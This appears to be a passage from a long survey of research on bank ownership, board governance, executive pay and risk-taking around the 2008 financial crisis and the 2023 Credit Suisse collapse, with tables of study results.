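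There is good reason to doubt this, because the average for the other banks in a country is almost the same for every bank there. The instrument therefore mostly compares countries, which is the comparison that fixed effects were meant to remove. Any national trait that makes ownership concentrated and banks fragile, such as weak courts or unstable politics, would bias the estimate. Laeven and Levine reply that ownership is very stable and that the result holds when they account for the volatility of the national economy. But while stable ownership rules out a quick reaction to bad years, lasting national differences could still shape both ownership and risk.

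They also tried the bank's founding year as an instrument, because older banks have had longer to spread their shares among many investors. Another instrument was whether the founder was still on the board. The first can fail because an old bank has survived every crisis since it opened, so it may be safer for reasons unrelated to its owners. The second can fail because a founder may leave the board when the bank is in trouble. A statistical test did not reject these instruments, but it mainly checks whether they give similar results, which they could do if they shared the same flaw.

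Laeven and Levine described their results on the link between ownership and risk as "initial, descriptive findings" and put more weight on how that link varies with national rules.

### The same rule at different banks

They reasoned that if owners want risk and managers don't, a rule that changes owners' incentives should have the most effect at banks where an owner is strong enough to act on them. If that pattern appeared, a rival explanation for the basic link would have to account for it too.

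The clearest result concerns deposit insurance. At widely held banks, insurance had no significant link to risk. At a bank whose largest owner was entitled to half the profits, the estimates imply a z-score of about 5 in a country with deposit insurance, compared with 16 in an otherwise similar country without it. In countries without insurance, banks with a larger owner were slightly safer, although this result is weak (significant only at the 10% level).

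This is close to what risk-shifting predicts, and harder to explain by short-term pressure. The weakness is that only about ten countries in the data had no deposit insurance, and those countries, which included Australia, Egypt and Israel, differ from the rest in many ways. American banks of the 1890s offer a better comparison. Many were run by their owners, and none had federal deposit insurance.

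The most surprising result is that stricter capital rules go with more risk at banks with a large enough owner. Laeven and Levine scored each country on how strictly it defined, checked and required bank capital. At a widely held bank, a one-standard-deviation rise in strictness goes with an increase in the z-score from 16 to about 23, and a higher score means a safer bank. At a bank whose largest owner is entitled to half the profits, the same rise goes with a *fall* to about 14. The estimated relationship reverses when the largest owner's share of the profits is about a third.

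Laeven and Levine suggest that strict capital rules make a bank less valuable to own, and that owners with enough power compensate by choosing riskier assets. Rules that keep banks out of businesses such as insurance and property were also associated with more risk at banks with a large owner, but with no significant change at widely held ones. The capital score measures how strict a country's rules are, so the result does not mean that a given bank becomes riskier when it has more equity. Countries may also have adopted strict rules because they already had trouble with banks controlled by powerful families or the state. Laeven and Levine tried to account for this by using the origins of each country's legal system and its religious composition as instruments for its banking rules, and the results held.

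The link between a large owner and risk also weakened where the law protected small shareholders better. At the highest shareholder-protection score in Laeven and Levine's data, which Canada, Chile, Hong Kong and India had, a larger owner was no longer associated with significantly more risk. Their explanation is that small shareholders with strong rights can already get managers to do what they want, so a large owner adds little. If this fully explained the pattern, widely held banks would be riskier in those countries than elsewhere, but the estimates show almost no difference. The results are at least as consistent with strong laws restraining the large owner.

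One of the two authors later concluded on the economics website VoxEU that supervisors with limited resources should spend a disproportionate share of them on banks with concentrated ownership. In the United States, at least, this would not have directed supervisors to the banks at the centre of the crisis, because more than 90% of the American banks in the sample were widely held, including the ten largest. The risk data end in 2001, or in 2004 for the one later check, so they can't show what large owners wanted during the mortgage boom or whether banks with a controlling shareholder lost more in 2008.

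The study supports a narrower claim, that around the turn of the century, large listed banks with a dominant owner were probably somewhat riskier than widely held ones. The difference was clearer where deposits were insured.

### Insiders who don't want new shareholders

Owners can also affect how quickly a bank rebuilds its equity after heavy losses. Suppose a bank's directors and executives own 3 million of its 10 million shares, or 30%. If the bank sells 5 million new shares to outsiders, the insiders' stake drops to 20%. The new money makes the bank safer, but the insiders lose some control, and with it perhaps some private advantages, such as cheap loans.

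Goetz, Laeven and Levine (2025), in *Do bank insiders impede equity issuances?*, tested whether insiders resist issuing new stock. They collected ownership data on about 600 US bank holding companies from 2003 to 2014. Even before the crisis, banks with more insider ownership relied less on common stock and more on retained profits. Once the crisis began, these banks sold significantly less new stock than comparable banks, and the gap in reliance on common stock between banks with high and low insider ownership grew by almost a quarter.

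Debt overhang could explain some reluctance to sell shares, but it affects every shareholder. Goetz and colleagues, however, found the strongest effect at banks whose insiders had larger loans from the bank, and at banks that outsiders found harder to understand. Control should be worth most to insiders at those banks, so the paper's explanation is convincing. Insiders' stakes also changed little within each bank over the period, which makes it less likely that the crisis determined who owned what.

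Insiders are a different group from the large owners in Laeven and Levine's study, since a director with 1% of the shares is an insider and an outside investment fund with 15% is not. The study of insiders examines how banks responded to their losses, and does not show that insiders had chosen more risk beforehand. It does mean that crisis share returns may make banks with more insider ownership look better than they were, because those banks sold less new stock at crisis prices.

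## Boards that favour shareholders

Most large American banks have no large owner, so their shareholders' influence runs mainly through the board. If risk-shifting theory is right, a board that serves diversified shareholders well should accept more risk than managers would choose. The official view after the crisis implies the opposite, since it blames the losses on boards that failed to control managers. To test which view is closer to the truth, researchers had to identify boards that served shareholders well, and many used ratings that were already being sold to investors.

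### What the scoring firms counted

One of the best-known ratings was the Corporate Governance Quotient. Institutional Shareholder Services, a firm that advises investors on how to vote, launched it for US companies in 2002 and for foreign ones in 2003. The risk-data firm RiskMetrics later took it over. Analysts read each company's regulatory filings, annual report and website, and checked whether it met each of a long list of set standards. Companies did not pay for the rating and could raise it only by changing their governance and disclosing the change.

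In their 2009 working paper, Beltratti and Stulz chose 44 items that the firm recorded for both US and foreign companies and built a separate index for each of four groups.

| Group | Items | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Board | 25 | Independence of directors, make-up of committees, size, transparency, working methods |
| Compensation | 10 | Options, share ownership and loans for executives and directors, and who decides on them |
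| Takeover | 6 | Poison pills, shares with unequal votes and other barriers to a bidder |
| Audit | 3 | Independence of the audit committee and the role of the auditors |

In these studies, shareholder-friendly governance means rules that scoring firms count as favouring shareholders. Companies scored better if they had an independent board and few barriers to takeover, such as poison pills. A poison pill lets a board make a hostile takeover very expensive, usually by offering cheap new shares to every shareholder except the bidder.

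One weakness of the ratings for banks is that they measure how well a company's rules protect shareholders against managers, but not how well they protect creditors and taxpayers. A board could also score highly even if its directors knew little about mortgage securities. Beltratti and Stulz acknowledged that the same rule can add value at one company and destroy it at another, and that regulation shapes governance more at banks than at other companies. Part of a bank's score may therefore reflect the influence of its regulator.

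### Strong boards before the crisis

*Strong boards, CEO power and bank risk-taking* (Pathan, 2009) tested the theory on pre-crisis data from 212 large US bank holding companies, covering 1997 to 2004. It defined a strong board as one likely to act in shareholders' interests. Banks took more risk when their boards were small and when their rules put fewer restrictions on shareholders' rights. They took less risk when the chief executive had more control over the board. The results held for several measures of risk.

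This is close to what the theory predicts, because it suggests that chief executives who could get their way chose caution. The study also measured risk directly, so hindsight about who lost money in 2008 could not affect the measure. But the finding came mainly from small boards and weak restrictions, not from independent directors, whom reformers most often ask for. Banks also choose their boards, and one that plans to grow quickly in riskier business might want a small board that can decide fast. In that case, the bank's strategy would explain both the small board and the risk.

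### The 164 largest banks

Beltratti and Stulz (2012), in *The credit crisis around the globe*, studied how banks with shareholder-friendly boards performed during the crisis. This published version of their working paper uses a larger sample, 164 banks in 32 countries, each with more than $50 billion in assets at the end of 2006. They measured performance by each bank's share return in dollars from July 2007 to December 2008. Todesco gives the main figures in *Good Governance Was Not a Blessing During the Credit Crisis*.

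| Banks | Average return in 2006 | Average return in the crisis |
|---|---|---|
| All 164 | 32% | −52% |
| Worst quarter in the crisis | 39% | −85% |
| Best quarter in the crisis | 26% | −15% |

As in the working paper, the banks that performed worst in the crisis had done better in 2006, but the gap here is 13 percentage points, compared with 25 among the 98 banks studied earlier. This makes the crisis look less like a simple reversal of the boom.

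Banks with more shareholder-friendly boards, as measured by the board index, had significantly lower returns during the crisis. No other feature of a bank's own governance, including whether it had a controlling shareholder, was significantly linked to those returns.

Among the working paper's 98 banks, each additional point on the board index was associated with a crisis return 5.04 percentage points lower when banks were compared within the same country. The worst-performing quarter of banks averaged 13.80 on the index and the best-performing quarter 10.84. By that estimate, the difference in index scores corresponds to about 15 percentage points of return, roughly a fifth of the 71-point gap between the two groups. The index remained significant after Beltratti and Stulz accounted for each bank's capital, deposits, size and 2006 return.

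So boards mattered, but how a bank was funded mattered at least as much. In the same working paper, a one-standard-deviation increase in the ratio of core capital to risk-weighted assets went with a crisis return almost 15 points higher. In the published study too, banks with more capital and more deposits did better. Banks that relied on short-term borrowing from the markets did worse, because those lenders could withdraw their money.

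### Were those banks already riskier in 2006?

Crisis returns measure shareholders' losses, so linking the board result to risk-taking requires measures of risk from before the crisis. Beltratti and Stulz concluded that banks with shareholder-friendly boards "were not less risky before the crisis". This counts against the view that such boards keep a bank safe, but it does not show that they made banks riskier.

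By one measure, banks with more shareholder-friendly boards did look riskier. In slides from 2012, Stulz reported that they had a lower "distance to default" in 2006. In the slides for an earlier version, Beltratti and Stulz calculated this from accounting figures, not share prices, so it is the same measure as the z-score.

However, the same measure was a poor guide to how banks fared in the crisis. Beltratti and Stulz report that the banks that did better had lower z-scores in 2006 and more firm-specific volatility in their share prices, yet their ratio of tangible equity was about 50% higher. If a bank has more equity and still has a lower z-score, its past profits must have been more volatile. The banks that did badly had steadier profits and thinner equity, a combination that looks safe until a bank suffers a loss unlike any in its record.

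The low z-scores of banks with shareholder-friendly boards are evidence that these banks took somewhat more conventional risk. They can't by themselves explain the banks' losses, because conventional measures missed the kind of risk that hurt banks most in 2008.

The earlier slides also report that banks with a controlling shareholder, defined there as one with more than 10% of the shares, had higher z-scores and less firm-specific volatility. Laeven and Levine had found the reverse. The two samples differ in date and bank size, and Laeven and Levine's estimate was weak when they compared banks within the same country. Still, large owners cannot have pushed banks towards risk everywhere and at all times.

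### Why would a good board choose this?

Beltratti and Stulz think that shareholder-friendly boards did what they believed would maximise shareholder wealth. These boards backed strategies that left their banks exposed to a crisis. The published paper adds that they may have done so "by taking advantage of implicit or explicit governmental guarantees", as quoted in strategy+business' *The Limits of Good Governance in the Great Recession*. In their own summary in *Banks and the Global Credit Crisis*, Beltratti and Stulz put more weight on risks that the market had rewarded and that then led to unexpectedly large losses.

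This reading is consistent with both risk-shifting and shared misjudgment. Whether a board exploited a guarantee or honestly overrated mortgage securities, it would have pleased shareholders in 2006 and lost their money in 2008.

It is also unclear exactly which risks these boards favoured. strategy+business reported that they invested more aggressively in highly rated subprime securities. But in 2009 Beltratti and Stulz noted that no public source recorded banks' subprime exposures, so they had to infer the link from returns. Stulz, Erel and Nadauld later estimated that highly rated slices of securitised debt made up 1.3% of assets at the average US bank in 2006 and only 0.2% at the median one, although Citigroup held 5.68%. They found no support for explanations based on bad incentives.

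Another study co-written by Stulz makes the losses look less like pure bad luck. Fahlenbrach, Prilmeier and Stulz compared large banks' returns in the 2007–08 crisis with their returns in the 1998 crisis, when Russia defaulted. According to Stulz's 2012 slides, a bank whose return was one percentage point lower in 1998 had a return about one percentage point lower in 2007–08. Banks that suffered in both crises tended to have fragile funding. A board could therefore have known that its bank's business model did badly in a panic. It might still have thought the profits between crises were worth the risk, especially if others would bear the worst losses.

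Another possible explanation is that good boards made managers admit bad news sooner. Beltratti and Stulz doubted this because banks with higher board scores also had worse returns in the month after Lehman's bankruptcy, when the average bank in the working paper lost 29%. Investors were most afraid of hidden losses then, so banks that had already disclosed theirs should have suffered less. Among 41 banks with suitable data, those with higher board scores also wrote off more relative to their assets. This could be because they had taken more risk or because they wrote off losses sooner.

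### Losing money by making a bank safer

Erkens, Hung and Matos (2012), in *Corporate governance in the 2007–2008 financial crisis*, found another reason why good boards might be associated with bad returns. They studied 296 financial firms in 30 countries, each with more than $10 billion in assets. Only 177 were banks or other lenders, and most of the rest were insurers. The main period they studied ran from January 2007 to September 2008, ending just before the large government rescues. The average firm's shares lost 29% over that period.

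Returns were worse at firms with a larger share of independent directors and, separately, at firms where institutional investors (organisations such as pension funds and asset managers that hold shares for other people) owned more of the stock. Among firms in the same country and industry, those with 10 percentage points more independent directors had returns about 4 points lower, and those with 10 points more institutional ownership had returns about 3 points lower. Having a large owner made no significant difference.

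Erkens and colleagues then asked whether these firms had taken more risk beforehand. They used two measures of risk. The first was the expected default frequency, which is the rating company Moody's estimate of the chance that a firm will default within a year, using a method derived from Merton's option mathematics. The second was the volatility of weekly share returns from 2004 to 2006.

Firms with more institutional ownership were riskier on both measures. The estimates imply that a firm with 10 percentage points more institutional ownership had an expected default frequency about 14% higher at the end of 2006. The typical frequency was only about 0.04% a year, or one default in well over 2,000 years. Investors could tell that some firms were riskier than others, but had little idea how dangerous any of them were. Risk-shifting would produce this pattern, but institutions may also have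 bought shares in firms that were already riskier. Later studies of institutional investors take up this question.

Board independence was not significantly linked to either measure. Erkens and colleagues concluded that independent directors had not encouraged more risk before the crisis, and looked at what boards did during it to explain the losses.

Of the 296 firms, 57 sold new shares, raising an average of 2% of their assets in new capital. In the three days around the announcement, these firms' shares fell by 2.3% relative to the world market, while the cost of insuring their debt against default also fell. Together, these movements suggest that value moved from shareholders to creditors, as with the limits on payouts in 2020. Debt overhang makes shareholders resist such sales, but these firms' boards went ahead with them.

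Erkens and colleagues found that firms with more independent boards raised more equity, even after accounting for how much the firms had written off. When they left out the 57 firms that sold shares, the link between independent boards and bad returns shrank by almost three-quarters and was no longer significant. The link between institutional ownership and bad returns barely changed.

This makes the board result harder to interpret. If an independent board sells shares at a very low price so that the bank survives, shareholders lose but almost everyone else gains, and the board will look like a failure in a study that measures only returns. Survival figures support the more favourable view. Only 2% of the firms that raised equity disappeared from the stock market during the crisis, compared with 11% of firms whose shares had performed similarly up to that point. Shareholders did not clearly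 benefit, since both groups had similar returns from then until the end of 2009.

Share issues may not explain the whole gap in returns, however. Excluding the firms that issued shares also excludes many of the firms with the largest losses, since heavy losses are the main reason to issue shares. If independent boards helped to cause those losses, excluding these firms would hide the effect. Share prices also fell too little when the issues were announced to account for the full gap, though investors had probably expected many of the issues and marked the shares down earlier.

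The finding about risk before the crisis is also uncertain. The estimate for independent boards is so imprecise that a share of independent directors 10 percentage points higher could have been associated with an expected default frequency anywhere from 14% lower to 28% higher. An effect as large as the one for institutional ownership is well within that range. Erkens and colleagues also counted every director who was not a full-time employee as independent, which would include a retired executive of the same bank.

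The two studies also differ on share sales. In the group of 41 banks, Beltratti and Stulz found no significant link between the board index and the amount of capital raised, once they accounted for write-offs. This is weak evidence against Erkens and colleagues, because the sample was tiny and the board index covers far more than independence, but it is a reason not to treat their explanation as settled.

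The effect of outside monitoring may also depend on what shareholders need protection from. Earlier studies of the Asian crisis of 1997–98, cited by Erkens and colleagues, found that firms with more outside monitoring did better. The explanation they gave was that managers took more from their companies as prospects worsened, which monitoring helped to limit. Monitoring is useful against theft, but theft was a small part of what went wrong at large Western banks in 2008.

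### Risk managers who could say no

A bank whose board serves shareholders can still employ someone with the authority to stop a bad trade. Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, measured that authority at large US bank holding companies. Their index included, among other things, whether the bank had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was among its best-paid executives, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. It also covered the experience of the board's risk committee and how often the committee met.

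During the crisis, banks that had scored higher beforehand had fewer bad loans, better share returns and less tail risk (exposure to rare, very large losses). From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year also went with less tail risk in the next. A z-score based on a few calm years is likely to miss tail risk.

Pay is a useful measure because a bank that pays its risk officer far less than its traders shows that it intends to give the traders more influence. Simply creating a risk committee seems to do little. Erkens and colleagues found no significant link between whether a firm had one and its returns during the crisis.

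Cautious banks may hire strong risk managers because they are already cautious. Ellul and Yerramilli use earlier scores, which makes it less likely that a bad year explains the result, but a bank's lasting culture could still explain both its controls and its losses. If so, copying the controls would help less than one would expect from the study. Even then, its result is consistent with the finding on boards. Kirkpatrick was probably right that weak risk oversight did great damage at banks such as UBS, but it doesn't follow that shareholders with more power would have demanded better oversight.

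### Laws that let directors weigh other interests

Studies that compare governance across banks leave open why the banks differ. Researchers can avoid this problem by studying changes in state law, because a bank does not choose when they happen.

Under traditional US law, directors owe their duties to shareholders. From the 1980s, states began passing constituency statutes, and 35 had one by 2012. These statutes allow directors to also consider the interests of others, such as creditors, employees and suppliers. A wave of hostile takeovers prompted the laws, but more than half also apply to ordinary business decisions.

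Leung, Song and Chen (2019), in *Does Bank Stakeholder Orientation Enhance Financial Stability?*, used the different dates on which states passed these laws to study 939 listed US bank holding companies from 1986 to 2012. They compared the change in risk at banks whose state passed such a law with the change over the same years at banks whose state did not. This comparison removes the effect of anything that affected all banks equally, such as a national recession.

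| Outcome | Change after the law, relative to the sample average |
|---|---|
| Volatility of the bank's shares | −6.6% |
| Firm-specific part of that volatility | −7.9% |
| Z-score | +15.4% |
| Ratio of capital to assets | +6.9% |

Banks also shifted their lending towards safer borrowers. Profitability did not change significantly on average, but it rose at banks that had been taking a lot of risk, which suggests that some of that risk had not been profitable. In the 2007–09 crisis, banks already covered by a law had returns 13.8 to 33.8 percentage points higher than nearby banks of similar size.

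Several checks favour the study's explanation. Banks in the two groups followed similar trends in the two years before a law passed, and riskier banking in a state did not make it pass a law sooner. Comparing banks on either side of a state border, where economic conditions are much alike, gave similar results.

A rival explanation is that the laws mainly protected managers from takeovers and let them enjoy a quiet life. But Leung and colleagues found that the effect was concentrated in laws that cover ordinary decisions as well as takeovers, and that banks were about as likely as before to be involved in acquisitions. The distinction matters less for the question of shareholder power, because shareholders had less control and banks took less risk whether directors cared more about creditors or managers had more freedom.

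This is better evidence of cause and effect than any comparison of board scores, but it is not overwhelming. When Leung and colleagues randomly reassigned the laws to states or years 5,000 times, the actual drop in risk was larger than the drop in at least 90% of these trials. That is a modest standard, since chance alone could produce a drop that large up to one time in ten. The crisis gap also looks too large for a law that raised z-scores by about 15% to explain fully, so other differences between the banks probably contributed.

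The laws also don't cover the banks that did most to endanger the system. JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup and Bank of America are all incorporated in Delaware, which has never passed such a law. The laws allow directors to weigh other interests but don't require it, so their effect depends on whether directors want to.

### More votes for shareholders after 2008

Governments nevertheless responded to the crisis by giving shareholders more power. The Dodd-Frank Act, the main US response, gave shareholders of listed companies a vote on executives' pay at least once every three years, known as say-on-pay. Britain had introduced such votes before the crisis and later made part of them binding, and Swiss voters approved binding votes in 2013. When Stulz presented the finding about boards in 2012, he asked why Dodd-Frank had included governance measures at all.

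Becht and colleagues go further and argue that the reforms made matters worse. On their account, say-on-pay, pay in deferred shares and greater shareholder engagement all align managers' interests more closely with those of shareholders, whose appetite for risk was the problem. They would instead give creditors and deposit insurers seats on bank boards and tie executives' pay to creditors' interests.

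The argument follows from the theory, and the state laws give it some support, since loosening directors' duty to shareholders seems to have reduced risk. But a vote on pay constrains directors much less than a legal duty does. In the United States the vote does not bind the board, and shareholders usually approve what the board proposes, so such votes may have changed risk little in either direction. The studies of boards before 2008 can't show whether these votes increased risk. That would require comparing banks that became subject to them with similar banks that did not.

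Becht and colleagues' main recent example is Credit Suisse, a bank that collapsed in March 2023 and was bought by its rival UBS in a rescue that the Swiss government arranged. They point out that it had adopted the reforms, including votes on pay, deferred pay and clawbacks, which let a bank take back pay it has already awarded. Its capital exceeded the regulatory requirement. They blame the collapse on "excessive shareholder influence" and argue that, as losses mounted, the board gambled for resurrection by choosing ever riskier strategies.

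Other accounts of Credit Suisse focus more on poor management. The bank suffered its largest single loss, about $5.5 billion, in March 2021, when Archegos, a firm that invested one family's fortune, defaulted. The law firm Paul, Weiss investigated for the board and in July 2021 blamed "a fundamental failure of management and controls" in a business focused on short-term profits. Credit Suisse had earned less than $20 million from Archegos in 2020.

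Those numbers don't look like risk-shifting, because the profit was tiny and the bank's equity of more than 40 billion Swiss francs absorbed all the loss. Short-term pressure or incompetence fits better. A powerful shareholder who understood the position would have wanted to close it.

The Swiss regulator FINMA reported in December 2023 that Credit Suisse had failed to carry out its strategies and had lost the trust of clients and investors through repeated scandals and management errors. Customers withdrew more than 100 billion francs in the last quarter of 2022. The board's final plan, announced that October, was to shrink the investment bank and raise 4 billion francs of new equity. A board gambling for resurrection, meaning one that takes large risks in the hope of saving a failing bank, would have avoided both steps.

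Becht and colleagues have a case for the years before that. The stock market valued Credit Suisse at far less than the equity in its accounts, a sign that investors saw little value in its future business, and owners have less reason to be careful when a bank's future business is worth little. The board also kept a large investment bank through years of losses. In April 2022 shareholders refused to release the board and managers from liability for 2020, but that was a year after the Archegos loss and is weak evidence of what they had wanted before it.

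Credit Suisse therefore shows that a bank can adopt the post-2008 governance reforms and still fail. Its collapse is much weaker evidence that the reforms caused the failure, since UBS was subject to the same Swiss law on pay votes and was healthy enough to buy Credit Suisse.

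## Executive pay tied to the share price

A board can bring its managers' interests closer to those of shareholders by paying them in shares or options. During the 1990s, American banks increasingly paid their executives in stock options, and by 2006 the typical chief executive of a large US bank held shares and options worth about eight times a year's pay. If diversified shareholders want more risk than managers do, this kind of pay should make a bank riskier. But it also leaves managers with much of their wealth in one company, which gives them a reason to be careful. AI labs also give their staff shares.

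### What each kind of pay rewards

A stock option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price, usually the market price on the day the company grants it. Suppose a bank's shares trade at $40, and the bank can make a small bet or a large one. The small bet is equally likely to move the share price up or down by $5, and the large bet is equally likely to move it up or down by $20.

| Holding | Worth after ±$5 | Average | Worth after ±$20 | Average |
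|---|---|---|---|---|
| One share | $45 or $35 | $40 | $60 or $20 | $40 |
| Option to buy at $40 | $5 or $0 | $2.50 | $20 or $0 | $10 |
| Option to buy at $15 | $30 or $20 | $25 | $45 or $5 | $25 |

The larger bet quadruples the average payoff of the option to buy at $40, because its holder gains from every dollar above $40 but loses nothing more as the price falls further below it. The option to buy at $15 pays off either way, so it behaves like a share and doesn't reward volatility. Options often end up like this when an executive has held them for years while the share price climbed.

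The table leaves out risk-shifting, through which a larger bet can also raise the average value of the shares. An executive who owns shares then gains along with the other shareholders. But an executive with $30 million in the bank's shares and little other wealth may still refuse the bet, because losing that money would hurt more than gaining another $30 million would help. Owning shares can therefore make an executive bolder or more cautious, and theory doesn't establish which effect is stronger.

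Cash bonuses reward risk because they can't fall below zero. Suppose an executive receives 1% of each year's profit and nothing after a loss. A strategy that reliably earns $100 million pays a bonus of $1 million. A strategy that is equally likely to earn $400 million or lose $200 million has the same average profit, but its average bonus is $2 million. But an executive who depends on bonuses also needs the bank to survive to pay the next one. *Did Executive Compensation Encourage Extreme Risk-taking in Financial Institutions?* (Kogut and Harnal, 2011) followed 117 financial firms from 1995 to 2008. It found that pay in shares and options raised the estimated probability of default, while cash bonuses, the main target of public anger after the crisis, lowered it.

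### Dollar and volatility incentives

Researchers usually reduce an executive's holdings to two numbers. The dollar incentive is the change in the executive's wealth when the share price rises by 1%. The volatility incentive is the change in that wealth when the share price becomes more volatile, and it comes mainly from options.

Suppose a chief executive holds a million shares, each worth $40, and 500,000 options to buy shares at $40 at the end of five years. If the shares have an annual volatility of 25% and pay no dividend, and the interest rate is 4%, each option is worth about $12 under the Black-Scholes formula.

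| Holding | Value | Gain if the price rises 1% | Gain if volatility rises from 25% to 26% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 shares | $40.0 million | $400,000 | not counted |
| 500,000 options | $6.1 million | $148,000 | $146,000 |
| Total | $46.1 million | $548,000 | $146,000 |

The dollar incentive is $548,000 and the volatility incentive is $146,000. Researchers conventionally count only options when they calculate the volatility incentive. Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2010), in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, warn that this may understate the reward for volatility at banks, where leverage makes shares behave like options.

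At large US commercial banks between 1994 and 2006, the median chief executive stood to gain about $361,000 from a 1% rise in the share price and about $63,000 from a one-percentage-point rise in volatility. A strategy that raised volatility by 10 percentage points would therefore add about $630,000 to the value of the options, but a fall of less than 2% in the share price would cancel that gain. Options gave the typical chief executive a reason to accept volatility, but a much stronger reason to raise the share price.

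### Pay and risk before the crisis

*Does Stock Option-Based Executive Compensation Induce Risk-Taking?* (Chen, Steiner and Whyte, 2006) is one of the few studies of this question that predate the crisis. It covers commercial banks from 1992 to 2000. Chen and colleagues found that banks used options more after deregulation. They also found that banks that paid more in options, or whose executives had more wealth in options, had more volatile shares, with larger market-wide and firm-specific swings. They concluded that options had encouraged managers to take risks, and that managers' fear for their own concentrated wealth had not outweighed this effect.

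A board may instead decide on a riskier strategy first and then grant options to get its executives to carry it out. *Executive Compensation and Business Policy Choices at U.S. Commercial Banks* (DeYoung, Peng and Yan, 2013) tries to allow for this with a model in which pay and strategy influence each other. The estimates below come from the 2010 working paper, which covers 134 banks and 200 chief executives from 1994 to 2006.

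| Feature of the bank | Change if the volatility incentive is 10% higher | Change if the dollar incentive is 10% higher |
|---|---|---|
| Share of income from fees and other non-interest sources | +2.8% | −2.9% |
| Market-wide risk of its shares | +3.1% | −1.1% |
| Firm-specific risk of its shares | +2.0% | not significant |
| Provisions for bad loans | +6.7% | not significant |
| Mortgage securities without government backing | +10.3% | not significant |
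| Home mortgages kept on its books | −2.1% | not significant |
| Commercial property loans kept on its books | −3.2% | +2.8% |

Banks whose chief executives had more to gain from volatility made fewer property loans to hold on their own books. These banks earned more from fees, much of which came from making loans and selling them on, and bought more of the mortgage securities that later did so much damage. Chief executives with higher dollar incentives tended to run more traditional banks. On these estimates, shares made managers a little more cautious and options made them bolder. If a chief executive had 10% more of both, the bank would rely on fees about as much as before.

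The 10.3% rise in mortgage securities is small relative to total assets, because the average bank held only 1.6% of its assets in them and that share would rise to about 1.8%. The estimate for fees, by contrast, seems too large. A quarter of the bank-years had volatility incentives below $26,000 and a quarter had more than $198,000. Taken literally, the model implies that moving from the lower figure to the higher one, with the dollar incentive unchanged, would raise the fee share of income by about 21 percentage points. That is more than the gap between the lower and upper quarters of banks on that measure, so the estimate probably includes some of the effect of other differences between banks.

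The method is one likely cause. To isolate the effect of pay, DeYoung and colleagues had to assume that a chief executive's salary and years in the job affect a bank's strategy only through the two incentives. But a chief executive who has run a bank for twenty years might well prefer traditional lending regardless of how they are paid.

If the executives with most to gain from volatility bought more mortgage securities, some executives presumably knew the securities were risky. DeYoung and colleagues draw that conclusion and reject the claim that optimistic credit ratings had misled the banks. But these banks may just have been expanding fast and buying whatever was growing.

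Bank chief executives' rewards for volatility rose relative to those in other industries around 2000, just after a 1999 law let banks expand in investment banking and insurance, but their total pay did not. Boards seem to have wanted executives to use the new freedom, and the link between pay and strategy grew stronger. Boards also cut the reward for volatility where risk was already high, except at the very largest banks with strong growth prospects and a history of aggressive incentives. DeYoung said in the University of Kansas' *Professor examines risk-taking incentives of bank CEOs prior to financial crisis* (2012) that any limits on pay would do the most good at those banks. They are also the banks most likely to count on a rescue, though the study did not test whether that was why their boards did not cut the reward.

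A change in accounting rules gives a cleaner test. From the mid-2000s US companies had to deduct the value of options from their profits, and some banks cut back on them. Chu and Ma, economists at the University of South Carolina, found that these banks became more likely to sell their risky mortgages to be packaged into securities, mainly at large banks. The overall riskiness of the mortgages they approved did not change. Less option pay made the banks safer, but the same loans went to other investors, so it is doubtful that the financial system became safer.

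### Larger stakes and larger losses

Fahlenbrach and Stulz asked whether chief executives' holdings just before the crisis predicted how badly their banks did during it. They had complete pay data for 95 large US institutions, including investment banks, at the end of 2006. The median chief executive held shares and options worth $35.6 million and stood to gain about $468,000 from a 1% rise in the share price. The five largest stakes, from $281 million to more than $1 billion, belonged to the heads of Bear Stearns, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch, Countrywide and Corus Bankshares. By the end of 2009, all five firms had failed or sold themselves to a stronger bank.

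From July 2007 to December 2008, a dollar incentive one standard deviation higher, or almost five times as large, was associated with a share return 9.6 percentage points lower. Return on equity, an accounting measure of profit, was 10.5 points lower. The result was slightly stronger without the investment banks, so it did not depend on those few well-known firms. In the full sample, though, Fahlenbrach and Stulz found the estimate for share returns significant only at the 10% level.

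No other feature of pay predicted share returns after adjusting for the bank's size and its book value relative to its market value. Banks whose chief executives received larger cash bonuses relative to salary did worse, but the link disappeared with these adjustments. A stronger volatility incentive was, if anything, associated with better returns, but the link was not statistically significant. The percentage of the bank that the chief executive owned was not reliably linked to share returns either, though higher ownership was linked to lower accounting profits at deposit-taking banks.

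That last result may partly reflect bank size, because the same percentage stake creates a larger dollar incentive at a larger bank. When the shares rise by 1%, a chief executive who owns 1% of a $20 billion bank gains $2 million, while one who owns 1% of a $2 billion bank gains $200,000. If large banks did worse for other reasons, such as fragile funding, their chief executives' high dollar incentives would look harmful even if they had no effect.

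Fahlenbrach and Stulz included each bank's market value in both versions of the calculation. Their estimates imply the following changes in crisis returns.

| Change | In the version with dollar incentives | In the version with percentage owned |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive's incentive or percentage doubles | −4.3 points | −2.5 points (not significant) |
| Bank's market value doubles | −1.9 points (not significant) | −4.4 points |

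The two versions contain nearly the same information in different units, and each explains 20% of the variation in returns. When a bank doubles in value and the chief executive still owns 1% of it, the dollar incentive doubles too, so part of the dollar incentive's effect appears as an effect of size in the second version. The first version also compares chief executives with the same volatility incentive in dollars, so one with a higher dollar incentive has more shares but hardly any more options. In the second, options increase in step with shares.

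Size therefore can't explain the whole result, but the result is fragile, because it comes from fewer than 90 banks and is clear only for chief executives with more shares but not more options. Dollars are a sensible measure for decisions about strategy, because a strategy that adds 1% to the share price creates more wealth at a larger bank. If incentives are measured in percentages instead, these data give little reason to worry.

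The study also contradicts DeYoung and colleagues on which part of pay was dangerous. They found more risk where executives had options and less where they had shares, whereas Fahlenbrach and Stulz found larger losses where executives had shares and no harm from options. The results may differ partly because one study measures risk taken beforehand and the other measures losses afterwards. Beltratti and Stulz had found that banks with steady profits and thin equity suffered most, and a cautious-looking executive with a large stake could have been running such a bank. The results may also differ partly because few options rewarded volatility much at the end of 2006, when only 12% of those granted before 2007 were out of the money, meaning that the fixed price was above the market price.

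*CEO Option Compensation, Risk-taking and the Financial Crisis* (Luo and Song, 2012) repeated the crisis test with the total value of a chief executive's options instead of the volatility incentive, and found the opposite result. Banks whose chief executives' options were worth more took more risk, were more likely to fail and performed worse, while shareholdings made no difference. The effect came from options that executives could already exercise. But these options are worth most where the share price has risen most, so their value may partly reflect how much a bank had gained from the boom.

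### The money executives had already taken out

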